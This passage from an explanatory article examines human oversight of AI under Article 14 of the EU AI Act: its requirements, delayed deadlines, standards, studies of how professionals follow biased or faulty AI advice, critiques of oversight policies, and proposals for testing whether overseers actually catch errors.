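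The clause on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, not that they resist it. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when they received flawed advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no time limit for stopping a system. A provider could argue that overseers can catch errors even if they rarely do. The word "effectively" supports a stricter reading, but regulators and courts have not yet settled how strict it should be.

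### Two people for a biometric match

*Remote biometric identification* picks people out from a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The term excludes checks that only confirm a claimed identity, such as unlocking a phone. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

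The word "separately" matters because if two reviewers each independently let through 20% of false matches, together they let through 4%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and simply agrees, the figure stays at 20%.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. An officer may have to act before a second reviewer is available. But a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

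### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a bank. The provider must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. VDE, a German engineering association, lists further duties for deployers, such as following the instructions for use, checking that input data are relevant and representative, and suspending use if risks arise.

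Oversight can fail even if the provider of an AI system and the organisation using it each do their part. Suppose a provider tests its hiring system with managers who spend five minutes on each applicant, and an employer then gives one manager 200 applicants a day. Reviewing them at the tested pace would take almost 17 hours. The provider does not set the manager's workload, and the employer may not know how long the reviews took in the test.

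The EU has softened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent overseers.

### When the duties begin

Article 14 is not yet binding. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it days before that date. The stated reasons were delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

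| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by the relevant date, for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Already on the market by the relevant date, for other users | Only after a significant change in design |

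The exemption for older systems could last a long time. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling that system to private employers without complying, as long as the design stays the same. Many AI products change often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates regulators count as significant.

Cars and aircraft come under their own EU safety laws, so Article 14 would not apply directly to a system like BlueCruise or MCAS. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into the same category and obliged the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for other products, including medical devices, where existing EU law protects people at least as well.

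### Guidelines and standards

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, but don't explain how to oversee it. The Commission still has to publish guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already offers a non-binding guide to human oversight.

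The most important document may be a European standard that is still in draft. The German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. DIN's list of contents includes reaction times, situations where nobody could intervene fast enough, safe stopping and testing for automation bias. Testing for automation bias could make Article 14's call for awareness of it measurable, if the final version requires tests with real users.

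An international draft also exists, the ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

### A biased AI and 1,411 professionals

The right to override an AI protects people only if overseers use it on the right decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested this.

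The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Their job was to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As borrowers, they received 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, while the "generic" ones also used gender and nationality. The generic models were more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85%, although the team had no separate data for a final test. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

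In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender bias in their choices | Towards women | Disappeared | Towards men |
| Nationality bias in their choices | Towards Germans | Not reduced | Towards Germans |

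The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to AI advice rather than automation bias, but the generic AI still changed who was chosen. At 55%, the applicant the AI prefers wins 100 more of every 1,000 such contests than the other applicant. A biased AI can do a lot of harm even when people ignore it almost half the time, because its nudges all push in the same direction.

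Professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, so anyone who overrode the generic AI to avoid discrimination could expect to earn less. The amounts were only a few euros, and adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for real work, but real employers also reward performance. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

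EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the Commission's summary, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who make one decision at a time with little guidance. It did not test overseers whose main job was to find and correct bias.

### Staff who resisted wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, gives a more encouraging result from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, a tool has helped them by using county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20.

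For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even for the highest-risk category, where the default was to investigate and staff needed a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

The staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the score left out, and could look up the family's history themselves. They had also done this work before they had the tool. In the European experiment, by contrast, the professionals saw only the characteristics that the researchers had given the AI. They could know that the generic AI was biased, but had no independent way to tell whether it was wrong about a particular person.

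The fault affected real decisions by experienced staff, so the finding is more realistic than a laboratory result. But the researchers did not assign the errors at random, so the affected cases may have differed in other ways. Staff were less likely to follow erroneous output, but this does not mean that they caught most of the errors. The study also did not establish whether their decisions left children safer.

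The two studies suggest that overseers do better when they have evidence of their own and real discretion. An employer who gives a reviewer only the AI's score and the data behind it has little reason to expect useful corrections.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that most people cannot reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. Requiring them to do so therefore does not make the algorithm safe, and it can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

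*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a 2020 case in which the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Individual staff may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

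One reply to Green is that people sometimes do correct errors, as the hotline staff seem to have done. Another is that the AI Act combines oversight with requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after providers have met them. A company also cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer.

These replies weaken the charge that oversight excuses bad systems, but they do not remove it. A provider may still be tempted to leave a known weakness in place and list "human review" as the remedy. Green's proposal addresses this. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. Green thus objects mainly to untested oversight, and Article 14 would be easier to defend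 if regulators demanded the same kind of evidence.

### What effective oversight needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a week-long seminar in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Its framework judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. For this, overseers need to:

- have the relevant information in time;
- notice it;
- interpret it correctly;
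- have the authority, skill and willingness to act;
- have an intervention available that would work in the situation.

A failure at any point can make the rest useless. Ofqual's advisers lacked authority, while the professionals in the European experiment lacked independent information.

The framework also divides oversight among several people. In the hiring example, a manager checks individual applicants and gets a warning when a transcript is unreliable. A technician monitors whether scores for different groups diverge, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment. Any of them can pass a problem to the others, and the technician and the compliance officer can stop the system.

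This arrangement is particularly well suited to detecting discrimination, because a manager comparing two applicants cannot see a pattern across hundreds. If a biased AI raises the chance that a man beats an equally good woman from 50% to 55%, an analyst needs about 780 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Adding overseers can also lead each one to leave problems to the others. When the researchers filled in their template for the hiring case, they found this risk between two of the formally assigned roles. They also applied the template to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but nobody has yet measured whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

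### Testing more than the stop button

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking compliance. An inspector can work through a list, confirming that staff have had training and that a stop button exists. Or researchers can observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct errors. Applied to the five requirements, the difference might look like this:

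| Requirement | On a checklist | In a test with overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits | Staff completed a course | Share of unsuitable cases that staff recognise |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Staff received a warning | How much more often staff give a wrong answer when the AI suggests it |
| Interpret output | The screen shows an explanation | Share of outputs that staff explain correctly |
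| Override | An override function exists | Share of planted errors corrected, and share of right outputs wrongly overridden |
| Stop | A stop button exists | Time to reach a safe state, compared with the time available |

A test of overriding has to count mistakes in both directions. The simple model of harm used earlier left out the errors that people add by overriding correct output. With f as the share of correct outputs that overseers wrongly override, it becomes:

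harm rate = e × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose that a regulator has 40 overseers review 50 credit decisions each, and that 5 of each 50 contain planted errors. They detect 120 of the 200 errors (d = 0.6) and correctly repair 90 of those (r = 0.75). They also wrongly override 90 of the 1,800 correct decisions (f = 0.05). The table applies these invented results to 10,000 routine cases, in which the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and to 10,000 doubtful ones, in which it is wrong 30% of the time:

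| | Routine cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 200 | 3,000 |
| Errors that overseers correct | 90 | 1,350 |
| Errors that remain | 110 | 1,650 |
| New errors from wrong overrides | 490 | 350 |
| Total errors after oversight | 600 | 2,000 |

The same overseers cut errors by a third in doubtful cases but triple them in routine ones. In routine cases, they would do more good than harm only if they wrongly overrode fewer than about 0.9% of correct decisions. Both arrangements would have passed a checklist. From the test, the deployer would know to send overseers the doubtful cases, if the system can identify them, and to check a sample of the rest.

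Like other planted-error studies, the test could overestimate how well overseers catch errors, because real errors are rarer and staff may be unusually careful during a test. A deployer could reduce both problems by occasionally planting errors in ordinary work, if it made sure that no planted error reached a real applicant.

Discrimination needs a different test, because a single case may have no agreed right answer. A regulator could give overseers matched applications that differ only in gender or nationality, and measure how often each version succeeds with and without the AI. This would not settle every dispute, because some definitions of fairness conflict with each other.

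The main objection to such tests is the resources they require. They need people who know how to run user studies, and a result for credit scoring may not apply to hiring. The tests may also have to be repeated when the AI is updated or the staff change. Langer and colleagues warn that they could overburden providers and deployers, and suggest adding a test with users when a checklist gives an unclear result.

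Using a checklist to decide which systems to test would save money, but ineffective oversight can pass a checklist. A regulator should therefore also test some systems that passed, chosen partly at random and partly by how much harm an error could do. Providers could supply the first evidence by testing typical overseers before sale, much as the FDA expects of many medical device makers. Deployers would then need to repeat a smaller version of the test with their own staff at their normal workload, because the provider's test cannot show what happens when one manager has 200 applicants to review by the end of the day.
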